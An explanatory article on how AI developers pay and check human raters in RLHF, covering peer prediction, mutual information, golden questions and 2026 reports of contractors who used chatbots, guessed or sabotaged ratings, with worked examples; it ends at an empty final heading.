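# Paying for honest and careful human feedback in AI training: automatic evaluators that resist manipulation

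## Why human feedback is hard to check, and the idea of scoring it against other people's

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. A company or researcher (the collector) pays people (raters) to compare, score or criticise what the model writes, then adjusts the model to write more of what the raters favoured. There is usually no answer key to check the raters' work against, so a guess or an opinion copied from a chatbot looks just like careful work.

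An automatic evaluator is a program that scores a piece of feedback without a person judging it. Researchers have tried to build evaluators under which careful and truthful feedback earns the most. Many of their designs build on peer prediction, a method from 2005 that scores one rater's report by how well it helps predict another rater's report about the same item.

### How ratings become training

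*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the usual training sequence. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to continue text and trains it further on good answers written by people. Such answers are slow and expensive to write, and qualities like tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct version. So the developer then shows raters two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better, which is an easier question. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When someone asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

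Many such choices together train a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a number, r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties the numbers to the choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal r each win half the time, and an answer whose r is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The developer fits the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with a high r, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, because it could otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of improving.

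Nothing in this chain separates a considered choice from a guess. If 80% of careful raters prefer answer A, the fitted gap in r is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. But if a quarter of the labels are coin flips, A's share falls to 72.5% and the gap to 0.97. Buying more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of the wrong gap more precise. Errors that lean in one direction do even more harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar ones: longer answers look more helpful to raters, and a fluent wrong answer can beat a correct one.

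### What the collector cannot see

A rater might need ten minutes to read two long answers and check their claims, but only a second to click on one of them. The collector sees only the click, so it can't observe the extra effort that careful rating takes.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the labels come from paid annotators in managed crowdwork or contractor arrangements. It presents as plausible and testable the claim that these working conditions systematically distort the labels, and offers a framework for auditing this. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judgments also vary with fatigue, expertise, instructions and interface design, and some tasks have no single correct preference. For example, one user may want detail that another finds too wordy.

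One solution is for the collector to supply the standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI did this when choosing raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained with RLHF. The company counted it against applicants if they agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time, and it also graded sample answers the applicants wrote. This test is sensible when the researchers' preferences are the target, as OpenAI's researchers openly said they were. But because it is a test for choosing raters, it gives little assurance that they will still be careful after many comparisons. It also doesn't help a collector who wants to learn something the researchers don't already know.

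Even a willing and attentive rater may have no real opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of many ratings on contested matters. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research, including a classic study in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random answers. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The labels therefore depend a good deal on which raters the collector keeps, although without an answer key nobody can tell whether the verdicts were better before or after. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the problem to be milder where one answer is clearly better than the other.

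The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has funded a related project, led by John Duchi, on what data agents need to reflect honest human preferences (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*).

### Signals, reports and scoring rules

Theorists distinguish a rater's signal, which is what she comes to believe about an item after looking at it, from her report, which is what she submits. A dataset doesn't separate the two. She can look and report honestly, look and lie, or submit something without looking, perhaps a low-effort signal such as a chatbot's label or a guess from the title.

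If the truth came out later, the collector could use a proper scoring rule, a formula from weather forecasting that pays a forecaster most, on average, for stating true beliefs. Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and her pay equals the probability she gave to the weather that arrives. Reporting 70% earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% earns her 0.70, so this formula rewards exaggeration.

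The logarithmic score, or log score, removes that temptation. It equals the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

score = ln(stated probability of the actual outcome)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the score is a penalty whose best possible value is 0. The forecaster who believes 70% now expects a score of −0.611 if she states 70%, −0.765 if she states 90%, and −0.693 if she states 50%. No other statement gives her a higher expected score than the honest one. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change this ranking, and the collector will need both adjustments later.

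Another proper rule is the quadratic rule, whose score is twice the stated probability of the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. This score has a lower bound, whereas the log score falls without limit as the stated probability of the actual outcome approaches zero.

### The 2005 mechanism

For most feedback, the collector never learns the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, kept the scoring rule but replaced the missing truth with another rater's report. They had in mind product reviews, academic refereeing and sites such as eBay, where opinions also take effort to form and people may have reasons to distort them. Their scheme works as follows.

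1. He writes down how common each type of item is, and how likely a rater is to receive each signal from each type.
2. He has several raters look at the same item separately. Each submits only her signal, for example "good" or "bad".
3. For each rater he picks one of the others as her peer.
4. He treats the rater's report as true and works out, by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence), how probable each possible report from the peer now is.
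5. He looks at what the peer in fact reported, and scores the rater on the probability that step 4 gave to it.

The collector uses the rater's report to forecast her peer's report, so she doesn't have to make the forecast herself. If she reports her real signal, the forecast matches what she would believe if she did the calculation. If she reports anything else, she is scored on a forecast that she thinks is wrong. She can expect a proper scoring rule to pay most for a forecast that matches her beliefs, so she does best by reporting honestly, provided she expects her peer to be honest too. A rule is incentive compatible if honest and careful work is each rater's best choice when the others work that way too.

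This method works only if different signals lead to different expectations about the peer. Otherwise, the collector's forecast would be the same whatever the rater wrote. The preprint of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) contains a proof that this condition fails only by numerical coincidence, as long as different types of item produce different patterns of signals.

### A worked example

Let items be good or bad with equal chance, and let each rater who looks see the truth 80% of the time. Two raters who look get the same signal when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so a peer agrees with probability 0.68. When a rater reports "good", the collector therefore forecasts that the peer will report "good" with probability 0.68 and "bad" with probability 0.32. The rater scores ln 0.68 = −0.386 if the reports match and ln 0.32 = −1.139 if they do not. Against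 an honest peer, her expected score depends on what she does:

| What the rater does | Chance of a match | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Looks, and reports her signal | 0.68 | −0.627 |
| Writes "good" every time without looking | 0.50 | −0.763 |
| Looks, and reports the opposite | 0.32 | −0.898 |

Honest work earns a higher expected score, but examining each item takes effort. Suppose the rater values that effort at 10 cents per item. Careful work raises the expected score by 0.136 over the best a rater can do without looking, so the collector must pay more than 0.10/0.136 dollars, or about 74 cents, per unit of score. The preprint's general method is to divide the cost of effort by the difference between the expected score with a signal and the best expected score without one. The required payment rises quickly as the signals get weaker, because that difference shrinks.

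Every payment so far is negative, so nobody would take the job. The collector can add a constant to each payment without changing anyone's incentives. With 85 cents added per item, a match pays about 56 cents and a mismatch just under 1 cent. A careful rater earns 38.6 cents on average, and a rater who never looks earns 28.6. The 10-cent difference only just covers the effort, and most of the money goes toward making the job worth accepting. A collector who is unsure how much money would make the effort worthwhile for raters would want to pay well above 74 cents per unit.

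In this example the log score amounts to a bonus for agreement, but only because the example is balanced. Miller and colleagues use a lopsided example that shows why Bayes' rule is needed. Good products yield a favourable signal 85% of the time and bad products 45%, so favourable signals are common overall (65%). A rater who had a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that her peer had a good one. A bonus for agreement would therefore lead her to hide her bad experience. Under the log score, she expects −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she lies. Lying scores worse because a favourable report makes the collector forecast a 71% chance of another favourable report, which she knows is too high. The log score thus protects raters with unusual observations, who are often the ones the collector most needs to hear from.

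That protection depends on step 1. Suppose raters are still right 80% of the time, but 90% of the items are good while the collector still believes that half are. A rater who sees "bad" now expects her peer to report "good" with probability 0.62. The collector, using the wrong proportions, still scores her as in the table and so unknowingly rewards her for lying. She expects a score of −0.68 for writing "good" and −0.85 for truthfully writing "bad".

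Miller and colleagues assumed that the collector and the raters all know how signals and items are related, and suggested estimating this relation from past ratings. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this requirement a major impediment to using peer prediction in practice. Later designs avoid it by learning the relation from many similar tasks, by asking raters to predict one another's answers, or by using a language model as the predictor.

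The preprint describes other weak points. A rater may know something about her peer that the collector does not. An economist on a mixed panel, for instance, may have a fair idea of what the computer scientists will like, and can gain by shifting her ratings towards it. Raters might also collude. In the worked example, a group that always wrote "good" would match every time and earn more than honest raters do. Finally, people may not believe that honesty pays. A careful rater in the example fails to match her peer on almost one item in three, and she may well blame these mismatches on her honesty when they are due to chance.

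### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, put peer prediction on a more general footing. They proposed paying each rater according to the mutual information between her report and a peer's, that is, how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about the other. For reports X and Y the definition is

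I(X;Y) = Σ Pr(x,y) × ln [ Pr(x,y) / (Pr(x) × Pr(y)) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of possible reports. The quantity is zero when the two reports are unrelated and positive otherwise.

For a single pair of reports, the logarithm in the formula equals ln Pr(y given x) − ln Pr(y), which is the log score of a forecast of the peer's report y that uses the rater's report x, minus the log score of a forecast made without it. In the worked example, a collector who has not yet heard from the rater gives her peer's report even odds, for a score of −0.693. Her honest report raises the average score to −0.627. The difference, 0.066, is the mutual information between the two reports. A rater who always writes "good" has zero mutual information with everyone.

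Mutual information is attractive because of a theorem, the data processing inequality. If someone makes a new report Z from X alone, by any rule, random or not, then I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Y). A rater therefore cannot raise her report's mutual information with a peer's report by altering hers without adding information. Suppose that the rater in the example reports a coin toss instead of her signal on half the items. She then matches her peer 59% of the time, and the mutual information drops from 0.066 to 0.016, about a quarter of its original value.

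The same reasoning covers written feedback. Padding a review with stock sentences or rewording it in a more authoritative tone counts as processing under the theorem, so neither can raise the true score on average, though either may raise the score on a single item by chance. This is why mutual information looks like a good basis for a manipulation-resistant evaluator, one whose score can't be raised by changes that add no information. The peer also doesn't have to be an expert. If the peer in the example were right only 60% of the time, careful work would still score higher than half-hearted work, but both scores would be much smaller and so harder to tell apart from noise.

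The guarantee has limits, and gaming tends to happen where it does not hold. It applies to the true probabilities, while a working evaluator has only estimates. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) prove an approximate version for scores that a language model computes, in which the possible error depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The guarantee also does not cover information from outside. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's opinion brings in another signal instead of processing her own, and if her peer consulted the same chatbot, the two reports share much information that neither rater worked for.

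Another rater calls every good item "bad" and every bad item "good". Anyone who knew of the swap could undo it, so her reports carry exactly as much information as honest ones, 0.066. The 2005 mechanism still gives her the lowest score in the table, because the collector knows in advance what a "good" report should imply about a peer's report. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that in certain settings, no truthful mechanism without this knowledge can pay strictly more for honest reports than for consistently swapped ones.

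### Inducing good work, measuring it, and resisting gaming

A collector may score feedback to make raters work carefully, to measure the quality of their work, or to prevent anyone from inflating the result. No single property of a score achieves all three, though people often speak as if one did.

To get careful work, the extra pay for being careful has to cover the extra effort. At 10 cents per unit of score instead of 74, the careful rater in the example would gain only 1.4 cents for 10 cents' worth of effort. She would have no reason to look at the items, even though the scoring formula would be as proper as before.

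Xu and colleagues distinguish paying a rater from measuring the quality of her report. To motivate her, the collector can score how accurately her report predicts the peer's, but to judge the report he needs to know how much it improves on a forecast made without it. She can't influence that baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change her choices, but it greatly changes comparisons between raters. On a batch where 95% of reports are "good", a forecast that ignores the rater has an expected log score of −0.199. A rater who contributes nothing can therefore score far better on that batch than a careful rater does on the evenly balanced one, where the expected score is −0.627. Mutual information, which is the expected gain over the baseline, ranks them correctly, giving 0 for the first rater and 0.066 for the careful one.

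It also takes far more data to measure how carefully a rater works than to motivate her. A rater responds to what she expects to earn, so a payment rule can motivate her from the first item. But over ten items, a careful rater matches an honest peer 6.8 times on average and a guesser 5 times, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 for each. A collector who dismissed whichever scored lower would sometimes dismiss the careful one. Over a hundred items, the averages are 68 and 50, with a standard deviation of about 5, and such mistakes become rare. Xu and colleagues therefore test whether their evaluator's scores track human ratings of quality, and not only whether better reports score higher on average.

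An evaluator can resist gaming even when the dataset it scores is worthless as it stands. The rater who swaps her labels adds no information and gains nothing in mutual information, so the evaluator meets the definition. But a collector who trains a reward model on her labels will teach it to score the worse answers higher.

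## The 2026 reports of AI trainers who used chatbots, guessed or sabotaged

On 22 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents and on three contractors who spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. According to one document, these projects can have more than 10,000 contractors. In Project Lily, which the site had described a week earlier, hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT, then rate and criticise its replies.

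One contractor said colleagues used AI all the time, and that little else got people dismissed so quickly. A contractor who admitted using it shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use. Their guidelines forbid all AI detectors, including GPTZero, as unreliable, and forbid reviewers to use AI themselves, even Grammarly. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell a rater why they suspect her, because that would help her hide her AI use. Most of these clues need written text. When a rater only clicks on an answer, a reviewer has little evidence besides speed, and a rater who copies a chatbot's choice can wait before clicking.

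Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes people as soon as it confirms they have used one. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and sometimes wanted to sabotage them. This person either chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

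Three AI trainers gave New Scientist similar accounts in June 2026, which HuffPost Greece summarised. "Alice" said every company she had worked for had clear rules against chatbots, but she didn't think they could stop people using them. She told her chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing and believed only the most careless trainers got caught. "Bob" broke the rules himself and was then promoted to a job catching others. His employer's software took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab. "Carol" was terrified of losing her income, so she began asking a chatbot to check her work for mistakes, and ended up running everything through one.

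### Pay and insecure contracts

Alice argued that companies that want good data should offer good contracts. Instead, she said, they pay struggling people very little and end projects without warning. Other reports describe similar conditions. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* covers a study of 35 European contributors to Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. They earned an average of €1,214 a month from Outlier, and many relied on it for at least 70% of their income. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), Outlier's terms let it suspend pay during an investigation and close an account immediately for any reason. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on another project said that the client had sharply cut the time for each task and that she lost pay on tasks that ran over.

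A rule like that discourages careful rating, because raters risk their pay by checking every claim but not by guessing. Raters who expect the project to end next week also have little reason to build a reputation for good work.

Low pay is only part of the explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Project Lily reportedly paid over $50 an hour, yet one of its reviewers called the work "very rote" and complained of changing, contradictory guidelines. A higher hourly rate gives people more to lose if they get caught, but it pays guessers and careful raters the same as long as nobody can tell them apart.

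### How common it is

These reports all come from a handful of anonymous people, and none of them gives a rate. In a project of 10,000 contractors, a hundred who used chatbots would be 1%, but they could easily give colleagues the impression that chatbot use is very common. No measured rate of such behavior among AI-training contractors seems to be public.

The best available measurement comes from online research studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to their records on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. The participants had used ChatGPT to help with 1.00% of their 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of them had done so at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

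Two other results are relevant to AI training. Over half of the assisted submissions involved a fixed-format answer, such as a choice or rating, and over half involved something personal, such as an attitude or preference. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 from studies known to prohibit AI.

The rate among AI trainers could well be higher. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and about three quarters of the people who donated them also used another AI service more than once a month. Assistance was also more likely in longer and better-paid studies, and expert AI-training tasks are often both. But the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT, and Prolific participants don't usually have reviewers checking their work for AI use.

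The platform also matters a great deal. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of the Prolific group and over 80% of the Mechanical Turk group. They inferred this mainly from records of typing, copying and pasting, and could not confirm it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the researchers' survey.

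If AI trainers resemble the Prolific group, a collector could solve much of the problem by finding a few people. Without the top 5% of that group, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. But finding them requires scoring each rater across many tasks, since a single copied answer may look normal.

### Four failures and their remedies

The contractor who clicked at random was saving effort. Paying more for careful work can help prevent this if the extra pay covers the extra time, as in the payment rules of the previous section.

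Copying from a chatbot is harder to deal with because a copied label may be accurate, but the collector has paid for a human judgment and received one he could have bought from the chatbot for almost nothing. Copied labels also agree with each other. In the earlier example, two careful raters agree on 68% of items, but two raters who paste in the same chatbot's labels agree on all of them, so the 2005 mechanism pays them more than honest raters. A collector has to discount what a chatbot would have answered, or detect the copying statistically. Carol's early habit falls somewhere between copying and working unaided, because a rater who forms her own view and then has it checked still contributes something of her own.

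Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that training on AI-written material is probably not causing the "collapse" many people fear, in which models lose much of their ability. He said that even 10% human data would prevent it. But developers still lose the human judgment they wanted when trainers use chatbots.

A rater who deliberately distorts labels does more damage than one who guesses. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, A's share falls to 77%, but if that tenth always picks B, it falls to 72%. The saboteur was right that one person among hundreds barely matters, but thirty among three hundred would matter. Extra pay may not change the mind of someone who wants the model to fail, so the collector has to find these raters and discard their labels. Raters who want to steer a model towards their own views are another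 problem, because they may be perfectly careful.

Finally, a rater may work hard, get no outside help and want the model to improve, but still have no settled opinion on the question, and neither pay nor monitoring will give her one.

### Raters with no settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such raters in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people give scores from 0 to 100. They took pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

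They propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer at another time, with different wording, in a different order, and on other items that involve the same value. None of these checks would reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, since both raters may be consistent.

To test consistency over time, they examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to an identical prompt and reply. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", answers with no opinion behind them. For example, one person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.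 Four more looked like confusion about the task, and only one like a genuine preference that was still forming. These proportions depend on the researchers' judgment of which content could support an opinion. They also cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

To study the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request worded differently.

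The more consistent raters also judged prompts to be more harmful, which is why dropping the inconsistent ones flipped so many majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters tend to be permissive. Part of the gap may come from the scale itself, because someone who clicks at random between 0 and 100 averages 50, which looks permissive on any prompt that others rate at 80. Someone who gives every prompt 100 also counts as perfectly consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

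Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain all of this, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. This is a good answer to the suspicion that some raters never pay attention, but a weaker one to the possibility that ordinary raters read the difficult questions and click through the greetings.

Scoring such a rater against her peers could make matters worse. She has no signal to report, so a bonus for informative reports gives her a reason to look for anything else that predicts her peers' reports, such as the length of the answer or a chatbot's verdict. It would be more useful to let her say she has no preference, or to repeat a few questions to learn which topics people hold stable views on.

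### What counts as an honest rating

So far "honest" has meant that a rater reports what she believes, but the question she should answer depends on her role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the designers' preferences to cases they have no time to judge, and should then answer as they would. She may provide evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or she may belong to a representative group of citizens whose decision has authority because of who they are, whether or not it matches any outside standard.

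Instructions often don't make clear whose standards raters should apply. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could judge that by company policy, her own values or the community's. Two raters could then answer honestly and still disagree.

Coyne considers agreement between raters a sensible check when they extend the designers' preferences or give evidence about facts, because they are all trying to reach the same conclusion. He thinks it is out of place when they represent the range of public opinion or exercise authority. Peer prediction rewards something subtler than agreement, but the same division largely applies. It suits questions such as whether an answer contains a false claim, where one careful reader's report helps to predict another's. It could also suit asking whether most people would find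 an answer offensive, since a rater with unusual views can still answer that honestly. If she is asked what she herself prefers, her honest answer may score poorly.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers and 20% the longer, and that the shorter answer is equally likely to be A or B. Two raters drawn at random agree 68% of the time. That is the same figure as in the earlier example, where everyone was looking for the same truth and sometimes missed it. A collector who sees only pairs of reports can't tell the two situations apart, so he uses the same forecasts and the same log score:

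| What the rater does | Chance of a match | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers shorter answers and says so | 0.80 | −0.536 |
| Prefers longer answers and says so | 0.20 | −0.989 |
| Prefers longer answers but picks the shorter | 0.80 | −0.536 |
| Picks A every time without reading | 0.50 | −0.763 |

The sincere minority rater earns less than someone who doesn't read the answers, and she could earn as much as the majority by hiding her taste. In the previous section, the log score protected raters with unusual experiences because the collector's forecasts allowed for them. Here she knows that her taste is unusual, but the collector's forecasts don't take that into account.

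She does better under mutual information. If the collector computes it separately for each rater over many comparisons, both groups get 0.193, because a rater's choices help predict the others' equally well whether the rater reliably picks the longer answer or the shorter one. But a saboteur who prefers short answers and always picks the long one would submit exactly the same reports as she does, and so would be paid the same. If her preferences had no relation to other people's, she would get nothing under mutual information either.

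Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into parts and deciding the rater's role in each. A collector could then score raters' reports of factual errors against their peers' reports, and count the votes of a representative sample on matters of taste. Some of those voters would still guess, but repeating questions might catch them. This compares a rater's answers only with her own, so it doesn't penalise unusual opinions.

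## Hidden questions with known answers

Golden questions are tasks with known answers that a data collector hides among ordinary ones. The collector takes correct answers to them as a sign that the rater is careful with the rest. They are an old tool in crowdsourcing, where many tasks, such as labelling images, have a correct answer. Comparisons of AI answers usually don't, so the collector has to find the few that do. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) work out how to choose such questions and how to tie a bonus to them in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

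### A bonus for passing a test

They use a standard model from economics, in which one party pays another whose effort he can't see:

1. The collector announces a base payment, a bonus and a test.
2. The rater decides how much effort to make, knowing the rules.
3. The collector looks at her answers to n golden questions and finds the level of effort that would make those answers most probable.
4. He pays the bonus if this estimate reaches the pass mark.

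In the simplest version, effort is the share of items the rater reads properly, and she tosses a coin for the rest. If the golden answers are beyond doubt, a rater who reads 60% of the items gets 80% of the golden questions right on average, because she correctly answers the 60% she reads and half of the other 40%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when a rater chooses her effort after seeing the rules, her chance of failing falls only at a rate of about 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. With more golden questions, luck matters less, so she needs a smaller safety margin and can reduce her effort. If her effort were fixed above the pass mark, she could fail only through bad luck, and the chance of that would fall exponentially as n grows.

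Suppose a batch has 1,000 items, reading each one costs the rater 10 cents' worth of effort, and the collector pays a $200 bonus for getting at least 80% of the golden questions right. If she maximises her expected pay minus her effort, she does the following:

| Golden questions | Share of items she reads | Chance she misses the bonus | Chance if she kept reading 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
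| 80 | 76% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| 320 | 70% | 0.7% | less than one in a billion |

If the pass mark is fixed, then, adding golden questions reduces her effort towards the 60% that is just enough to pass. To keep her reading 83% of the items, the collector has to raise the pass mark as he adds questions, which keeps her close to failing.

The rate follows from comparing the benefit and cost of a little more effort. Reading one more item matters only if her score would otherwise have fallen just short. Her chance of passing therefore rises most steeply near the pass mark, where its slope is proportional to √n. Plotted against effort, the slope is a bell curve about 1/√n wide. She adds effort until the slope times the bonus equals the marginal cost of effort. This effort level exceeds the pass mark by an amount proportional to √(log n / n), and her chance of failing there is proportional to 1/√(n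 log n).

The uncertainty costs the collector money because most people want to be compensated for risky pay. His loss, compared with a collector who could see effort directly, shrinks at the same slow rate. Liu, Cai and colleagues also show that no other pass-or-fail test can guarantee a faster rate.

### Choosing the questions

The model implies two criteria for golden questions. A golden question needs an answer that careful raters would agree on, because when the options are nearly equal, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the rater made an effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues give the example of two similar histories of the bed, where either choice is reasonable. A golden question also needs to look like the ordinary tasks, or the rater can recognize it and make an effort only on the questions that are checked.

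To find such questions in bulk, they have the collector keep the comparisons where an existing reward model's prediction is furthest from an even split. Human experts can then remove the bad ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions.

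They tested the idea on 90 Prolific participants, who each chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 of the participants, the same two questions also contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1", as in the attention checks that survey researchers use. The other seven comparisons had fairly clear answers too, so that the researchers could measure accuracy:

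| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real golden questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, but the evidence is weak. With seven comparisons per person and 45 people per group, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of at least 5 points, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment provides evidence about whether golden questions identify careful raters, but it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered the same one.

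The two criteria also conflict. The comparisons a reward model scores with the most confidence tend to be the easiest, and a rater may be able to answer them without reading much. One of the golden questions asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One answer began by calling this a nasty strategy, and the other by explaining how to do it. A rater who reads only first lines would pass this question but could still miss a false claim in the third paragraph of an ordinary item.

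### Asking the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, compares two ways of checking raters on ordinary items. In the first, an expert labels some of the same items as the rater, and the collector counts how often their labels match. In the second, the rater unknowingly labels some items twice, and the collector counts how often her two labels match.

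Expert checks work badly when the items are close calls, since a careful rater will often disagree with the expert. Suppose 70% of careful raters would prefer answer A on every item, and the expert always picks A. A rater who reads everything agrees with the expert 70% of the time, and one who reads 80% of the items and guesses on the rest agrees 66% of the time. The collector needs about 1,500 expert labels to tell them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

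However, if the careful rater makes the same choice again on 95% of repeated items, the other rater does so on 86%, and about 100 repeats are enough.

Real datasets are often clearer than this example. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 expert checks to bring errors down to a reasonable level on three of four datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. They point out that if a rater labels 1,000 items a week, a collector who can afford a few hundred expert checks on each rater every week might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, though the collector would then need a way to check the experts.

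Self-consistency checks are weak because they assume that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or always copies the same chatbot, will agree with herself almost perfectly. The collector can swap the order of the two answers to catch raters who always click on the left, but this doesn't catch those who use the other shortcuts. A rater who recognises a repeated item can also give the same answer again.

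Careful people may also be less consistent than the calculation assumes. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical rater gave clearly different scores to the two items in more than half of the very similar pairs she had rated. Those scores were on a 100-point scale, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a choice between two answers. The method can also tolerate a good deal of inconsistency. In the example above, repeats remain more informative than expert checks as long as careful raters agree with themselves more than 70% of the time. But a collector who sets the pass mark without knowing how consistent careful raters are could easily fail some of them.

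### Paying by the question

Liu, Wang and colleagues also study how to base pay on either kind of check. They find the same slow rate as above for a pass-or-fail bonus. If the collector instead pays in proportion to the share of checks that the rater passes, his loss from not seeing her effort shrinks like 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. No other way of paying shrinks the loss at a faster rate.

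If raters can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, a pass-or-fail bonus does much better, with a loss that shrinks exponentially, because raters can't cut back slightly. The researchers think a continuous choice of effort is more realistic for rating, since someone can always read a little less carefully.

Better checks help under both kinds of contract. In calculations with assumed pay and effort costs, self-consistency checks generally brought the collector closer to the ideal than expert checks did. The advantage was largest on the dataset with the most close comparisons. Expert checks do better only where the preference is clear and the expert and the rater share it, as they might on a factual question.

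Proportional pay gives the collector less control over how hard the rater works, as Liu, Cai and colleagues mention. Suppose the collector in the earlier example pays $210 times the share of golden questions the rater gets right. Each item she reads then adds 10.5 cents to her expected pay and costs her 10 cents, so she reads everything. If reading an item cost her 11 cents, she would read nothing. The pass-or-fail bonus would keep her above 60% in both cases, which is useful to a collector who can only guess what effort costs her.

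### Matters of taste, sabotage and copied answers

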